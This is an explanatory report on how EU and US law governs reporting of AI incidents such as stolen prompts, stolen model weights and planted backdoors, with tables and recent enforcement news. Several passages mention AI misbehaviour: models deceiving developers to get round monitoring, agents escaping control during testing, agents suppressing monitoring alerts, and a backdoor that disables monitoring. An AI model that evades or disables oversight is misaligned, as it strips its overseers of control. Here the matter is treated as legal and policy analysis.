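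Under the GDPR, the hospital is normally the controller of the personal data in its letters, and a host that runs a model on the hospital's instructions is a processor. The processor must warn the hospital of a breach without undue delay, but the GDPR sets no number of hours. European regulators generally treat the hospital as aware of the breach only once the processor has told it, so the hospital's 72-hour deadline for notifying the authority runs from then. If a host takes two days to warn a gateway, the gateway two days to warn a software company, and that company two days to warn the hospital, the authority may not hear until day nine, even though the hospital met its deadline.

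HIPAA, the US federal health-privacy law, gives a hospital up to 60 days to tell patients about a breach, and states have their own breach laws.

In November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus package, the European Commission proposed extending the European deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice to the authority only for high-risk breaches. EU governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026), no obligation has changed yet.

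### Rules for the largest models and high-risk systems

Few developers are large enough for the laws on advanced models. The EU's AI Act has extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes if training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. California and New York set the threshold at $10^{26}$. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, Covenant-72B needed

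$$6 \times (72 \times 10^9) \times (1.1 \times 10^{12}) \approx 4.8 \times 10^{23}$$

operations, about a twentieth of the European threshold and a two-hundredth of the American one. A hospital that fine-tunes somebody else's model doesn't become a "frontier developer" in either state, because it hasn't used that much computation itself.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Under the Act, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

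A code of practice, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds deadlines and explicitly includes the theft of weights. Signatories must update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The code is voluntary, and providers that don't sign it can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. The Commission's power to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

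California's law on frontier models, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives its four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without authority, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk, such as a model's help with a biological weapon, causes actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury
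- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition but sets a much shorter deadline. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

The AI Act has separate duties for high-risk systems, such as some medical devices and tools for screening job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets out the reporting rules. A second part of the Digital Omnibus, already law, postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

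| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What counts | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The controller, to the data protection authority and sometimes the people affected; the processor, to the controller | A personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours to the authority; otherwise without undue delay | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
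| AI Act, Article 55, with the code | The provider of a systemic-risk model, to the AI Office and sometimes national authorities | Serious incidents, which under the code include theft of weights | Under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| AI Act, Article 73 (postponed) | The provider of a high-risk system, to the market surveillance authority where the incident happened | Serious incidents linked to the system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National rules; up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching providers' main duties |
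| SB 53 | A frontier developer, to California's Office of Emergency Services | The four critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| RAISE Act (from 2027) | A frontier developer, to an office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The same four | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, for large developers only |

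In both states, a "large" developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million. California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery of the incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* starts its 72-hour deadline as soon as the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if it isn't certain.

Article 73 will also require a provider investigating an incident to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Retraining a poisoned model before informing them could therefore break the law as well as destroy evidence. Switching the model off and copying the weights should be safe.

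### Stolen prompts, copied weights and an early backdoor

The next table assumes that an incident has no other consequences.

| Rule | Stolen prompts with patients' details | Copied weights, no known harm | Backdoor found before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes, and the hospital probably has to tell the patients too | Only if the weights contain personal data | No, unless the attacker also reached personal data |
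| AI Act, Article 55, with the code | Usually not | Yes for signatories, within 5 days; unclear for others | No |
| AI Act, Article 73, once it applies | Only if a high-risk system caused the breach | No | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | No | Usually not |

**Stolen prompts.** The code's deadlines depend on the model's involvement in the incident. An intruder who uses a stolen password to take prompts from a log hasn't used the model, and the host that kept the log often isn't the model's developer. The duty to report the theft therefore comes almost entirely from the GDPR. The GDPR doesn't cover prompts that contain only company secrets, so a customer who wants to be told when those are stolen needs a clause in the contract.

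The code defines exfiltration as unauthorised "access or transfer", so a signatory may have to report an intruder who opened the weight file without copying it. Copying a model's abilities through its answers doesn't count, because the weights stay in secure storage. For a company that hasn't signed the code, the Act's definition requires one of the listed harms, and it is debatable whether losing a valuable file is serious harm to property.

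The American rule, California's SB 53, has a bigger gap because developers have to report stolen weights only after someone is hurt, which is too late for the state to prevent the injury. A thief might also use the weights months after the theft, and nobody may ever connect the harm with it. SB 53 does require large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights and to follow their own plan, so a theft could reveal a violation without being reportable itself.

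**The backdoor.** Under the code, an incident that could have happened but didn't is a near miss. Signatories don't have to report near misses separately, but they include any pattern of them in their report on a later, connected incident. A backdoor that makes a model write gibberish is clearly outside the two states' definition. One that switched off the developer's monitoring during internal use might fall under the fourth category, if a planted trigger counts as the model deceiving its developer. Large developers must also regularly send the states summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, which might include such a case.

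A developer who finds a backdoor doesn't have to warn other companies that trained on the same poisoned source. That seems a mistake, since those companies could still act on a warning.

### Are weights personal data?

Whether the theft of a weight file can be a personal data breach depends partly on whether a model that has memorised a patient's phone number contains personal data, which is still unsettled.

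Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a large language model doesn't contain personal data. It reasoned that a model stores fragments of words and the mathematical relations between them, not records about people, so merely storing the model isn't processing personal data. On this view, people's rights apply to the model's inputs and outputs, and stealing the model file alone would not be a personal data breach.

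The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a different position in December 2024. It said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous and that authorities should decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of extracting personal data from it and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries must both be insignificant. Regulators should consider every means someone is reasonably likely to use to get the data. France's regulator, the CNIL, also decides case by case and expects developers to test their models with attacks.

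The Board's test fits the technical evidence better. As Hamburg says, no single weight holds a phone number. But no single byte of a compressed or encrypted file holds its contents either, and people can still recover them. In the exercise, the patient's number appeared in six of 200 answers, which is not insignificant, and a thief with the weights could keep trying. A developer that trained with differential privacy and found no leaks in strong tests would have a much better argument that its model is anonymous.

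The Digital Omnibus probably won't settle this. The Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, but White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that governments want to keep the existing one. Until a court decides, a hospital that loses a fine-tuned model known to leak should notify within 72 hours. Sending an unnecessary notice would mean some paperwork and perhaps awkward questions, but failing to send a required one could leave patients unwarned and lead to a fine.

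### Enforcement so far

American authorities have mostly relied on older consumer-protection law. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations, CBS News reported. The FTC reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. These are investigations, not findings that either company broke the law.

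California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over its models' intrusion at Hugging Face and other incidents. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs and misled the public about its safety practices. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) adds the allegation that OpenAI withheld details from the attorney general.

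OpenAI says it has published technical and independent reports, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson says the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

According to news reports, the suit is based on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, not on SB 53's reporting duty. That makes sense, because nobody is known to have been injured at Hugging Face. The state seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of the 53 or more undisclosed incidents as one violation, the two would owe only about $265,000 in total, though courts can count violations in other ways. The state's requests for restitution, surrender of profits and binding court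 orders could matter far more.

Boone reports that the complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. This comes closer to SB 53's fourth category than the Hugging Face intrusion does. The public can't check whether OpenAI filed a report about it, because such reports are exempt from California's public records law. CalMatters (2025) notes that even the copies sent to legislators may have trade secrets removed. California will publish anonymised summaries from 2027, and New York from 2028.

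No penalty appears to have been published yet under SB 53 or the AI Act's incident rules. In February a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety framework. OpenAI denied this, citing proxy tests and the judgement of its internal experts, according to Fortune (2026). New York's attorney general created an AI enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

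### Sharing incidents voluntarily

Voluntary schemes could fill some of these gaps, but they serve different readers.

| Scheme | Where its information comes from | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | News reports | Everyone |
| AI Incident Database | Published reports that people submit and editors review | Everyone |
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Organisations that report their own incidents | Participating organisations, in anonymised form |
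| Frontier Model Forum | Large AI developers that have signed an agreement | Those developers |

The public databases are useful for research, but they can't include a theft that the victim kept quiet. Private schemes can quickly circulate an attacker's addresses or a poisoned source, because members don't have to reveal themselves to customers or competitors. But these schemes leave out most hospitals and small hosts, which may need the warning just as much.

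California also accepts reports from the public and encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would help officials spot repeated incidents, but it wouldn't by itself warn customers.

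### Whether to go public early

Early disclosure lets other people protect themselves. An immediate warning from Fireworks, for example, might have prevented the theft of Uber's driver data. Public notice also reaches people the company can't identify, such as the users who may have installed Cursor's malicious extension. If the intruder exploited a flaw in shared software, other companies need to know before the same thing happens to them.

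However, a company that announces a flaw before fixing it helps other attackers and may prompt the intruder to delete evidence. Early statements can also be falsely reassuring, as Fireworks' first account of its October break-in was.

Companies also worry that others will use their reports against them. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, says that the Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but that it's doubtful whether this will hold in practice. The California suit gives companies some reason to worry, since it cites the number of incidents OpenAI acknowledged to investigators. But the allegation relies on the gap between that number and the much smaller one OpenAI had published.

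Most of these objections concern what a company publishes, not whether it warns anyone. The company can tell affected customers within hours which keys to replace, without describing the flaw, and publish the details once it has fixed it. If it delays a public notice, it should record the reason and a date for reconsidering. Backdoors need more care, because publishing a backdoor's trigger lets anyone use it against copies of the model that are still running. The developer should first give the trigger privately to the companies that run those copies, and announce publicly which versions to stop using.
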